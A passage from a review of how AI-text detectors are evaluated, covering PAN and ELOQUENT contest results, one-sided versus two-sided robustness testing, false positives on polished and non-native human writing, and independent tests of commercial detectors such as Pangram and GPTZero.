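| 1st place (Macko) | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| 2nd place | 0.929 | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| 3rd place | 0.928 | 0.5% | 12.0% |
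| Baseline: word-frequency classifier | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| 21st place | 0.870 | 100% | 0% |
| Baseline: Binoculars | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |
| Baseline: text compression | 0.790 | 79.7% | 13.7% |

Macko, who also won PAN's contest on mixed texts, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B. He put look-alike letters into part of the training data and chose the final version by its results on 2,000 texts from 18 other datasets in seven languages. Bevendorff and colleagues credit both steps for the detector's performance. Most detectors did noticeably worse on ELOQUENT's texts than on the rest, but Macko's still did well. Its main weakness was machine text paraphrased with DIPPER, 42% of which it missed, though DIPPER often produced strings of punctuation or near-random words.

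Below first place, the mean score separates detectors poorly. The third-place system and the simple word-frequency baseline differ by 0.006 in mean score, but the baseline wrongly flags 20 times as many human texts, which most schools would consider the more important difference. The detector in 21st place flagged every text in the test and still finished above Binoculars, because machine texts outnumber human ones in many of the subsets and some subsets contain no human texts.

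The organisers say that eight entries beat the strongest baseline. One, from a team called "hello-world", has the same figures as that baseline in every column, so it was probably a copy, and seven is the better count.

#### The 2025 evasive texts

ELOQUENT's organisers picked 22 human texts of 350 to 700 words, from the Book of Esther to a 2011 piece of fan fiction. ChatGPT summarised each one, and the teams had a model write a new text from the summary. Forty-nine teams registered, but only five submitted anything. The table shows the average error of PAN's detectors on some of the submitted datasets, measured as 1 − C@1.

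| Dataset | Model | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Translated into another language and back, revised version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 |
| Translated into another language and back | Qwen3-8B | 0.62 |
| Output of an old model | GPT-2 | 0.48 |
| Translated and back, the first team's earlier version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.28 |
| Written in the voice of an invented person | Qwen3-8B | 0.08 |
| The 22 human texts | None | 0.14 |

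In the hardest dataset, detectors missed about 63% of the texts on average. Their error rate was less than half as high on the same team's earlier version, which used the same model and general technique, so even "back-translation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is too broad a class to predict a detector's results. The GPT-2 figure is surprising because the model dates from 2019. PAN's 2025 training texts came from much newer models, so many detectors may never have learned to recognize GPT-2's writing. As with NIST's pilot, these scores measure only evasion, so a text that reads badly can still score well.

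Detectors wrongly flagged the human texts 14.8% of the time on average. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute all of these errors to two texts, an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to large language models, and say that every detector classified the other 20 correctly. That can't be correct, because two texts out of 22 can produce an error rate of at most 9.1%, and the detector in 21st place flagged every human text it was given. Probably only these two texts misled most detectors, while a few poor detectors also flagged others.

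The label of the second text, an introduction to language models from 2025, is also less certain than the treaty's. The organisers accepted texts that had a documented version from before 2020 or came directly from their authors, so for this one they must have relied on the author's word that no AI helped.

#### The 2026 edition

For 2026 the organisers told the models to imitate the style of a particular human author. According to the task page, the test would also include new models, but its texts would come from the same domain as the training data. PAN set its software deadline for 7 May, while ELOQUENT planned to collect its teams' texts until the end of that month, so on this schedule nobody could adjust a detector after seeing the evasive texts. Both labs met in Jena in September to present their results.

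*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports official results for one entry, which came seventh with a mean score of 0.887 and an AUROC of 0.891. The entry combined a fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier with two simpler models based on style and word patterns. The same system scored 0.979 on the 2025 test set. Condrey does not say which measure this is, but the system's AUROC and mean score were almost equal on the 2026 texts. If 0.979 is the mean score, the system would have come second in 2025, ahead of the actual runner-up at 0.929.

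The drop suggests that the 2026 texts were harder, perhaps because of the imitated styles. It doesn't prove this, because PAN reused some of the 2025 texts in its 2026 training data, which may have given the 2026 system an advantage on the older test.

Condrey submitted 11 versions built from the same trained models, with different ways of combining and calibrating them. One ranked the texts almost as well as the best version, with an AUROC of 0.880, but its mean score was only 0.603 because it converted that ranking into verdicts poorly. A team's place in the contest therefore depends heavily on calibration, and a user who can reset the threshold might rank the same detectors differently.

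PAN also started a watermarking contest in 2026. Teams submit software that hides a mark in an existing text. The organisers then alter the text to evade detection, using methods they don't reveal, and the same software has to find the mark.

### Hidden texts, saved software and small fields

The best argument for hidden texts is that detectors score much lower on them. PAN's word-frequency baseline had a mean score of 0.978 on the validation texts that teams could see, and 0.922 on the hidden test of 2025. Condrey describes a larger drop in a related PAN contest of 2026, in which teams had to tell whether a human or a model had written the reasoning behind an answer. All the training examples were mathematics, but 84% of the test came from fields such as business and finance. A classifier that scored 0.97 on the validation data scored 0.69 on the test. A developer could honestly report only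 the validation score and still greatly overstate how well the classifier would do on other texts.

In NIST's pilot, teams ran their own detectors and uploaded the scores, so NIST doesn't have the detectors. PAN's teams submit working software to a platform called TIRA, which has collected more than 1,100 submissions since 2012. PAN's organisers can therefore run an old detector on new texts without its developers' help, and find out whether a lower score comes from harder texts or weaker detectors. Central scoring also makes mistakes easier to correct. An error in scoring the ELOQUENT texts made the 2025 scores PAN first published much too low for every system, and the organisers later corrected the whole ranking.

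Software submitted to PAN's main contest has to run without an internet connection, which excludes the strongest language models and detectors that exist only on a vendor's servers. In the contest on reasoning, teams uploaded answers instead of software, as Bevendorff and colleagues had planned, and could use any tool. Condrey won it with a score of 0.85, using the verdict of two Claude models when they agreed and a conventional classifier when they didn't. The main contest would not have allowed that system. Its winner is the best detector that teams could package and submit, which may not be the best available.

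Contests use newer generators than a benchmark like RAID, but some are already old when the results come out. NIST's contest included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were both more than two years old when NIST published its report in June 2025. PAN's 2025 set included models released only months before, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the workshop met that September. By late 2026 people mostly write with later models, and results from either contest apply to those only if detectors trained on older models still recognise their text.

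The contests' sets of human texts are small and narrow for the claims people might want to base on them. One error among ELOQUENT's 22 human texts changes the false positive rate (FPR) by 4.5 percentage points. NIST's 180 human summaries all cover news on 45 topics, and a detector that flagged one of them could plausibly have a true FPR of up to 2.6%. PAN has more human texts, but nearly two thirds of the ordinary ones in its 2025 test are passages from 19th-century novels, which were among the easiest for detectors to separate from machine imitations. Some labels are also imperfect, since o1-mini copied two paragraphs of a Charlotte Brontë novel before writing new text.

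The low turnout is harder to fix than the choice of texts. In 2025, about nine in ten of ELOQUENT's registered teams submitted nothing, and the organisers are considering a permanently open contest instead of a yearly deadline. With five generator teams, a detector faces only the techniques that a few researchers found interesting and had time to try. Bevendorff and colleagues list ten datasets for ELOQUENT and name no commercial humanizer in any of them, though many real evaders would use one. Beating these entries is a harder test for a detector than a familiar benchmark, but the score does not estimate how often it would catch people who pay for those tools.

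## Testing robustness on human text as well as machine text

A detector is robust if its error rates stay low after someone alters the texts it judges. Evaluators usually test this with one-sided evaluation, in which they alter the machine texts, leave the human texts unchanged, and call the detector robust if its score holds up. Li and colleagues built MGTEVAL this way, saying it avoids distorting human text unnecessarily. The design makes some sense, because someone who hands in a machine text has a motive to disguise it that an honest writer lacks.

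But a one-sided evaluation, which alters only the machine texts, can't show whether a detector would falsely flag altered human writing. If the human texts and the threshold stay the same, the false positive rate (FPR) is the same before and after the attack. For example, when Bao and colleagues compared humanized machine texts with untouched human texts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.627. This shows that humanizers help evaders, but not how often the detector would flag people who run their own drafts through the same tool.

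Human text also changes when people correct their grammar, reformat documents or ask chatbots to rephrase sentences. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Russian texts, criticizes researchers for modeling an attack as a hostile act on a finished text. Templates and length requirements shape human writing before it begins, with no intent to deceive, but robustness tests don't count them as attacks.

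### The two-sided study

In October 2026, *Attacking Only Half the Data* applied every alteration to both classes, which is two-sided evaluation. Let S be a detector's score, H and M the clean human and machine texts, and Hₐ and Mₐ the same texts after alteration a. The two measures are

AUROC₁(a) = AUROC(S(H), S(Mₐ))

AUROC₂(a) = AUROC(S(Hₐ), S(Mₐ))

The one-sided AUROC₁ compares altered machine texts with clean human texts, and the two-sided AUROC₂ compares them with altered human texts.

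The study drew 1,440 human and 720 machine texts from each of RAID and DetectRL. It tested Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT with three scoring models, Lastde, log-likelihood, log-rank, and two trained classifiers, RADAR and a RoBERTa model. It set each threshold to flag 1% of the texts in one half of the clean human sample, then kept that threshold fixed.

| | RAID | DetectRL |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations | 11 | 7 |
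| Detector-attack pairs | 99 | 63 |
| One-sided AUROC higher than on clean text | 22 | 17 |
| Significantly higher | 18 | 13 |
| Two-sided AUROC significantly higher | 0 | 0 |
| Two-sided AUROC significantly lower | 39 | 54 |
| Highest share of altered human texts flagged | 98% | 100% |

Of the 162 pairs, 39 seemed to gain from the attack when only one class was altered, 31 of them significantly. None gained significantly when both classes were altered. According to the paper, every significant one-sided gain became a significant two-sided loss, but its figures show this for only 29 of the 31. The other two pairs had small losses that were not significant.

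An attack can seem to help a detector because it makes all text look more machine-like. The study measured how far each class's average score moved, on a scale where clean human texts average 0 and clean machine texts average 1. In its example, invisible characters raised the human average by 2.3 and the machine average by 1.4, to about 2.3 and 2.4. Both averages are then far above that of clean human texts but almost equal to each other.

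The log-likelihood detector had an AUROC of 0.752 on clean RAID texts. Inserting invisible characters into only the machine texts raised this to 0.996, while inserting them into both human and machine texts lowered it to 0.576. At the threshold meant to flag 1% of human texts, the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts. On DetectRL, log-likelihood and log-rank each flagged all 1,440 altered human texts.

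A detector that performs better on clean text can do worse on human text containing invisible characters. In the study, switching Fast-DetectGPT to the larger pair of scoring models that its developers recommend raised its AUROC on clean RAID texts from 0.828 to 0.854. But with the larger models, the detector flagged 99.9% of human texts with invisible characters, up from 2%.

Two-sided AUROC can also overstate a detector's robustness. Replacing words with synonyms cut Binoculars' AUROC on RAID to 0.67 one-sided but only to 0.80 two-sided, because the change made human texts look more human too. An evader still gets the full benefit of the synonyms, since other people's essays stay unchanged. The detection rate at the fixed threshold shows the effect better. It fell from 74% to 30%, while Binoculars flagged almost none of the altered human texts. Reports are therefore most useful when they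 give the detection rate and the FPR at one fixed threshold, before and after the alteration.

### How AUROC can rise while detection falls

On RAID, machine paraphrasing raised Binoculars' one-sided AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its detection rate at an FPR of 1% from 74% to 68%. Both changes are significant, although the fall in detection could be as small as 0.8 percentage points.

AUROC is the share of human texts that a machine text outscores, averaged over all machine texts. The machine texts above the threshold outscore at least 99% of human texts, so we can count them as outscoring all of them and work out roughly how the missed texts did:

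Before: 0.74 × 1 + 0.26 × 0.44 ≈ 0.85

After: 0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 0.80 ≈ 0.94

Before paraphrasing, the machine texts that Binoculars missed scored higher than about 44% of human texts, so they looked slightly more human than the average human text. Afterwards, the missed texts scored higher than about 80%. This increase raises AUROC, but a text is flagged only if it scores higher than about 99% of human texts, so a school using this threshold gains nothing from the increase. Some texts that had been above the threshold also dropped below it. The study's explanation is that the paraphraser leaves its own signature and makes the machine texts' scores more uniform.

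Paraphrasing also raised the scores of human texts. Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, and its two-sided AUROC was 0.81, lower than on clean text.

After paraphrasing, all nine detectors caught fewer machine texts on RAID, but five caught more on DetectRL, including Binoculars (78%, up from 73%). Paraphrasing human texts increased false positives on both corpora, with Binoculars flagging 8% of the paraphrased human texts in DetectRL.

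### Which alterations lead to false accusations

The table shows the share of altered human texts that six of the nine detectors flagged at the 1% threshold. The last two columns are from DetectRL and the others from RAID.

| Detector | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters | Extra spaces | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Polishing | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
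| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 13% | 0% |
| Lastde | 10% | 71% | 1% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Log-likelihood | 98% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| RADAR | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 9% | 37% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% | 5% | 0% |

The most extreme rates come from invisible characters and look-alike letters, which few honest writers would add on purpose. Changes that resemble ordinary mistakes or habits, such as misspellings, extra spaces, British spelling and missing articles, left every detector's FPR at 2% or less.

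The polishing column is the most worrying for a school, because many students polish their writing with a language model and each of the nine detectors flagged between 5% and 14% of the polished human texts. Polishing also cut Binoculars' detection rate on machine texts from 73% to 60%. Binoculars' AUROC on DetectRL fell from 0.96 on clean text to 0.86 after polishing in the one-sided test and 0.75 in the two-sided test, so the usual one-sided test missed about half of the drop.

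### What cleaning the text can undo

Cleaning the text removes the most extreme false positive rates. Stripping out the invisible characters cut log-likelihood's FPR on the affected human texts from 98.5% to 1.0% at the same threshold. Cleaning also restores most of the detection lost to extra spaces and look-alike letters.

The cleaning method matters when text contains look-alike letters. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that a standard form of Unicode normalisation, which converts variant characters to a common form, had no effect. The attack still succeeded 41% of the time because the standard does not treat similar letters from different alphabets as the same. Using a table that matches each look-alike to its Latin letter cut the rate to 2%.

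*Attacking Only Half the Data* found that a longer table for reversing character substitutions is not always better. Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 entries that map to basic Latin characters, changed 15% of the clean RAID documents and raised the FPR on clean human text for four of the nine detectors. The paper's own 47-entry table changed only 3% of the documents and raised the FPR for none of the detectors. However, this table covers the letters that RAID's attack uses, and it reversed only 62% of the substitutions in DetectRL's version of the attack. A detector with a table that matches the test attack may therefore look better protected than it would be against an unfamiliar one.

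No cleaning step can restore the original words after synonym substitution or paraphrasing. The synonym attack replaced about a fifth of the words and kept the meaning better than paraphrasing did. It did the most harm to detectors that rely on word probabilities. Lastde's detection rate fell from 41% to 9%, while RADAR's fell only from 24% to 16%. *NormDetect* reports that cleaning repaired the damage from look-alike letters, but that scores computed on the cleaned texts still missed half of the machine text.

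The study also tested paraphrasing every document before scoring it, in the hope that an evader could not control the result. On 100 human and 100 machine texts, scoring five paraphrases of each lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.81, because paraphrasing removed much of the evidence of whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

### Text length and generator choice

Short texts can produce the same kind of false gain. The study cut some documents to 50 words and kept the thresholds it had set on full texts. RADAR's detection rate rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the human texts. Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate instead fell from 72% to 32%, while its FPR stayed at 1%. Binoculars was stable at every length.

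The earlier results on RAID showed that the choice of generator often affects detection more than any alteration to the text. Log-likelihood's AUROC on clean RAID text differed by 0.644 between its easiest and hardest generators, and RADAR's by 0.374. Every detector did best on a model with greedy decoding and worst on one with sampling. Each of the 22 combinations of model and decoding setting has only about 33 machine texts, so chance widens the gap between best and worst, but not enough to explain differences this large. A robustness result can therefore look good because the evaluator chose easy generators.

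### Human text polished by a model

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested polishing in more detail. They had five language models polish 300 human texts from six genres. The instructions specified either a degree of change, from "extremely minor" to "major", or a percentage of words to change. They kept the 14,413 polished texts whose meaning stayed close to the original and tested 12 detectors on them.

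GLTR flagged 6.8% of the untouched texts and 40.9% of those with extremely minor polishing by GPT-4o. More polishing often made little difference. One RoBERTa classifier flagged 47.7% of texts with minor changes and 52.0% of those with major ones. The choice of polishing model mattered more. Detectors flagged about 45% of the texts that Llama 2 had polished very lightly, against 25% to 32% for newer models, so two students who asked different models for the same help could get different verdicts.

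These rates are not directly comparable with the two-sided study's 5% to 14%. Saha and Feizi chose thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, and most detectors then wrongly flagged 1% to 8% of untouched human texts. Their test is also one-sided, but it alters the human texts instead of the machine texts. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) raises the same problem of flagging polished human text in Arabic. Many of the flags on polished texts would be correct under a rule that forbids all AI help.

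In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested newer commercial detectors on human reviews of scientific papers that LLMs had polished. They told the LLMs to preserve the content and discarded polished reviews that had grown by more than a quarter. On their harder set, with newer models and varied prompts, Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI" and GPTZero 3.4%. In the 2025 study, after extremely minor polishing by Llama 2, the figures were 42.6% and 64.7%. The detectors have probably improved, but the polishing models, the genre and the treatment of "Mixed" answers also changed. If "Mixed" counts as a flag, the 2026 figures rise to 25.3% for Pangram and 89.5% for GPTZero.

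The same team ran reviews through a commercial humanizer, this time altering both the human-written and the AI-written ones. The table shows the share of reviews that each detector labelled "AI" in an easier set.

| Detector | AI reviews | AI reviews, humanized | Polished human reviews | Polished human reviews, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 96.7% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 65.6% |
| Pangram | 100% | 44.6% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
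| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |

In a test on humanized AI reviews alone, GPTZero would look by far the most robust of the three detectors. But it also flagged two thirds of the human reviews after they were humanized, so much of its apparent robustness may come from detecting the humanizer. Pangram labelled another 48.2% of the humanized AI reviews "Mixed", which would count as detections only where the rules forbid all AI help.

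Lighter tools affected detection less. After the team accepted every suggestion from the grammar checker Grammarly on 100 human reviews, Pangram labelled 89 "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". When human reviews were machine-translated into another language and back, Pangram labelled at least 1% of them "AI" in every combination the team tried.

### Non-native and professionally edited writing

Detectors can mistake unaltered human writing for machine text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays, as noted earlier, but only 5% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged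 by at least one detector.

Liang and colleagues then altered the human texts. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, their average FPR fell to 11.8%, and when it simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their average FPR rose to 56.7%. The detectors were thus less likely to flag the TOEFL essays after a machine had edited them, which suggests that they responded to plain, predictable wording more than to machine authorship. Liang and colleagues concede that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. The groups differed in age and task as well as native language.

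Turnitin, which sells a detector that was not in the study, objected that the TOEFL essays were all under 150 words. It tested its detector on up to 2,000 texts for each combination of native or non-native writer and short or long text. On texts of 300 words or more, its minimum length, the two groups' FPRs did not differ significantly, and both were slightly above its 1% target. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and both FPRs were significantly above 1%. These results suggest that the 2023 finding may not hold for longer texts, at least for this product, but they don't refute it for short answers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) extends the concern to autistic writers, but describes the existing evidence about them as anecdotal.

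Park and colleagues compared 135,389 documents by non-native writers before and after editing by professional human editors, which avoided comparing different groups of writers. In the documents from 2018 to 2022, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's FPR from 25.2% to 31.6% and lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%. In another of the paper's analyses, the changes had the same directions but somewhat different sizes. Heavier editing moved scores further, though its extent explained at most 4% of the variation. The study included no machine texts, so its data can't show whether the same editing would help a machine text escape detection.

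### How often people alter their text

None of these studies measures how often each alteration occurs in real human writing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* says that people routinely change their text through grammar correction, formatting and even invisible characters, but gives no frequencies. If a share r of human texts has undergone an alteration, the FPR that users will see is

FPR = (1 − r) × FPR(clean) + r × FPR(altered)

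If one human text in a thousand contains invisible characters and Binoculars, at its 1% threshold, flags 62% of those, its overall FPR rises only from 1% to 1.06%. If 30% of human texts are polished and it flags 14% of those, the overall FPR is 4.9%. The shares of altered text are hypothetical, but they show that a moderate error rate on a common kind of text can raise the overall FPR far more than a high error rate on a rare kind. The study's headline rates of 98% and 100% are good evidence that one-sided tests hide failures, but poor estimates of how often a detector will wrongly flag people's writing in practice.

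Polishing appears to be common. Saha, Juneja and colleagues cite ChatGPT usage data in which users ask the model to change text they supplied in nearly two thirds of writing requests. This figure covers only chatbot requests, not all human writing, and some of the supplied texts may be machine-written. Park and colleagues' editing service changed about 96% of the documents it received, with a median of 17.5% of characters added or deleted, but its customers had paid for editing. Saha, Juneja and colleagues call real polishing behaviour "private and largely unobservable". Evaluators can still publish a detector's FPR for each alteration separately, and a university could then estimate r for its own students, for example from an anonymous survey.

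## Independent tests of commercial detectors

The detectors that schools and publishers buy are the hardest to compare. Their makers keep the models and training texts secret, so an outside tester can only submit texts and record the results. The tester usually pays for each text and can't tell whether the vendor trained on it, and the vendor may replace the model before anyone reads the findings. Vendors also choose which tests to publicise. Pangram's *Yes, AI detection can be accurate*, for example, promotes a favourable benchmark study by two University of Chicago researchers, which GPTZero disputed and reran.

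### Fourteen tools in 2023

Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 tools in spring 2023 for *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*. Twelve were open to the public, and the makers of the other two, Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck, supplied logins. Nine researchers each wrote or generated six documents, one for each row of the table. The second column gives the average share of documents that the tools classified correctly and with confidence.

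| Documents (nine of each) | Classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Human-written in English | 94% |
| Human-written in another language, machine-translated | 69% |
| ChatGPT, first set | 63% |
| ChatGPT, second set | 70% |
| ChatGPT, edited by hand | 30% |
| ChatGPT, rewritten by a paraphrasing tool | 15% |

Some tools returned a percentage and others a phrase such as "high risk", so Weber-Wulff and colleagues sorted every answer into five categories. If a tool rated a human text more than 80% human, the answer was a true negative. Lower ratings made it partially true, unclear, partially false or false. The researchers calculated accuracy in three ways, giving no credit, half credit or graded credit for partial answers. Turnitin had the highest accuracy under all three methods, with 76%, 79% and 81%. The researchers concluded that the results did not confirm the vendors' claims and that schools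 should not use the tools.

GPTZero flagged nine of the 18 human documents, always with its milder answer, "may include parts written by AI". Six of the nine were machine translations, for which that answer is defensible. GPTZero also flagged 33 of the 36 AI documents, so about one flag in five was wrong. The paper gives the proportion of false accusations among positive results as half, but that is the share of human documents GPTZero flagged.

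The ranking partly reflects differences in access to the tools. Several free tools accepted only short texts, so the researchers cut the ends off longer ones. Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck processed whole documents, and their makers knew a test was under way. Results were also unstable; for example, Check For AI rated the same document low risk and then, five days later, high risk. The test included only 18 human documents. Eight tools flagged none of them, but a tool with a false positive rate (FPR) of 15% would do that about one time in 20.

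The researchers wrote the human documents themselves and kept them off the internet, which is rare in later tests, so no vendor could have trained on them.

### The Chicago study

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) ran a much larger test on newer products. They declare no financial interest in the results. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each human passage, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote one of similar length. They tested Pangram, OriginalityAI, GPTZero and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2 text.

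Pangram separated human and AI passages almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every genre and model. The lowest values for OriginalityAI and GPTZero were 0.984 and 0.960. RoBERTa was often worse than chance.

The detectors made more errors on short texts. Jabarian and Imas used Youden's index to set a threshold for each genre. With these thresholds, Pangram made no errors on novels or résumés, and its worst result was missing 2% of the restaurant reviews written by Gemini. GPTZero missed 7% of those reviews and OriginalityAI missed 4.5%. The corpus also included about 160 human passages of under 50 words. OriginalityAI returned no score for some of these and their AI counterparts, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of the test on very short texts. In most categories, Pangram missed at most 7% of the very short AI texts, but it missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's news items, apparently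 two out of nine.

They also ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. Pangram missed no more than 5% of the rewritten passages in any genre and none of the novels or résumés. OriginalityAI missed between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. The test was limited to one humanizer and left the human passages unaltered. When Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer in 2026, Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 96% or more.

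At the fees the study lists, scoring the human passages and the four AI versions once would cost about $350 with Pangram, $640 with OriginalityAI and $880 with GPTZero. Jabarian and Imas calculate that Pangram costs 2.3 cents per AI passage caught, counting only the fees for AI passages. If one text in ten is AI-written, a school pays to check all ten to find that one, which raises the cost to about 23 cents.

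### What a score means

A score of 0.5 means different things in different products. Pangram's best threshold ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels, so a score of 0.01 would count as AI for a review and human for a novel. OriginalityAI's best threshold for novels was 0.003. With a threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages, although its AUROC shows that it generally scored them higher than human passages.

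In *This Paper Was Written with the Help of ChatGPT*, Li, Lee and Botelho found that older detectors varied widely in how well they separated human text from ChatGPT's. On abstracts from one conference, GPTZero's average score was 0.47 for human texts and 0.50 for ChatGPT's, while Originality.ai's averages were 0.08 and 0.96. ZeroGPT gave the human abstracts slightly higher AI scores than ChatGPT's.

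When detectors give verdicts in words, their FPR still depends on which verdicts count as flags. GPTZero answers "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" with low, medium or high confidence. Pangram uses similar labels but gives no confidence for the whole document. Isley and colleagues ran both on admissions essays from before ChatGPT and found very few "AI" verdicts. GPTZero's FPR would rise about tenfold if a university also acted on "Mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. Pangram's also rose sharply when "Mixed" counted as a flag.

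### Policy caps

Jabarian and Imas's answer is the policy cap, a limit on one error rate that an institution fixes before it compares detectors. If the cap c applies to false positives, the evaluator picks for each detector the lowest threshold τ that satisfies

FPR(τ) ≤ c

and then compares the miss rates at those thresholds. The calculation is the same as for the true positive rate at a fixed FPR, since the miss rate is 1 − TPR. The difference is that the buyer chooses the limit, according to how much harm a false accusation would do.

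If a school caps false positives at 0.5%, a detector may flag about ten of the 1,992 human passages. The evaluator ranks the human passages by the detector's score, sets the threshold where it flags ten, and counts the AI passages that score below it. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4, the hardest model for OriginalityAI and GPTZero to detect.

| Detector | Human passages flagged at a score of 0.5 | AI passages missed at a score of 0.5 | AI passages missed at a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed at a 1% cap |
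|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 2.2% | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.11% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 13.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 2.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram misses seven of the 1,992 AI passages, OriginalityAI misses about 459 and GPTZero misses all of them. Jabarian and Imas conclude that only Pangram meets this cap without losing its ability to detect AI text.

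GPTZero's 100% miss rate under the stricter cap is less serious than it looks. Nearly all its scores are close to 0 or 1, and it flags about 14 human passages at any threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. As with ZeroGPT on RAID, too many human passages share the top score, so GPTZero can meet that cap only by flagging nothing. A 1% cap allows 19 flagged human passages, so GPTZero meets it and overtakes OriginalityAI. A second sample of human passages could easily have produced nine flags instead of 14, and GPTZero would then have met the stricter cap. Pangram's lead at 1% is much firmer, with three missed passages to GPTZero's 58.

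As on RAID, the thresholds were set on the test texts, so the FPR could be above 0.5% on new texts. Under Rajendhran and colleagues' rule of 25 expected false positives, a threshold set at a 0.5% FPR needs 5,000 human texts. The corpus is too small to test the study's strictest cap, 0.01%, because a single false positive already gives an FPR of 0.05%.

### Gaps in the Chicago corpus

The corpus has no student essays or academic papers, the texts that schools and journals most need to check. All of it is in English, and the only mixed texts are those the humanizer produced. The models were prompted for a clear, human-like passage on a topic, and none imitated a particular writer or edited a human draft. Half of the human passages are excerpts from novels published before 2000, so the pooled error rates mostly reflect how detectors perform on old fiction and modern imitations of it.

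Because of a formatting fault, some of the human-written novel excerpts contain no full stops. This raised the average reading grade of the human excerpts from novels to 44.8, compared with 8 to 10 for the AI versions. A detector could recognise the excerpts without full stops as human from their punctuation alone. One of the short AI passages that Jabarian and Imas print as examples is Claude Sonnet 4 declining to write a joke, which is easy to identify as a chatbot's reply.

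The human passages all come from public datasets, and the vendors keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't rule out that a detector was trained on those passages, labeled "human". That would lower its FPR in the test but not on students' new work. Jabarian and Imas don't expect their results to last, and they call for regular published audits similar to bank stress tests.

### Tests from 2026

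Later tests mostly confirm Pangram's low false positive rate but not its near-perfect detection. Epoch AI's test used 495 human passages by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three recent models also wrote passages, some from a short prompt and others imitating one of these authors. The table counts "Mixed" verdicts on AI texts as misses.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
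| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| AI, short prompt, missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| AI, imitating an author, missed | 10.1% | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Scientific imitations only, missed | 25.3% | 24.2% | 29.3% |

Originality.ai's errors shifted from missing AI text to wrongly flagging human text. The Chicago study found few false flags but many misses at a cutoff score of 0.5. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai was the only detector that flagged human writing, mostly fiction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that it caught more AI text than its rivals but wrongly flagged more human text. Its maker may have changed the model, or the difference may come from the texts tested, but outsiders can't tell which.

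*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero made an error on 200 human texts from RAID. This result is weaker than it looks, because a detector with an FPR of 1.5% would make no errors on 200 human texts about one time in 20. Pangram had also trained its entry for the 2025 contest on RAID.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) presents the clearest challenge to the Chicago result. Pangram flagged one of 5,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Nakajima and Mizuno also had 23 model versions rewrite abstracts by reducing each to its key points and expanding these into a new paragraph. Pangram scored 400 rewrites from each version, and any verdict other than "fully human-written" counted as a detection. It still missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites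 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The miss rate also varied by field, from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences.

Pangram therefore stayed well under a 0.5% cap on its false positive rate but still lost much of its detection ability. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Jabarian and Imas set the threshold to match the cap, while Nakajima and Mizuno used the vendor's verdicts, which had a false positive rate of about 0.02%. A lower threshold might have caught more rewrites, but most customers who rely on the verdict get the vendor's threshold.

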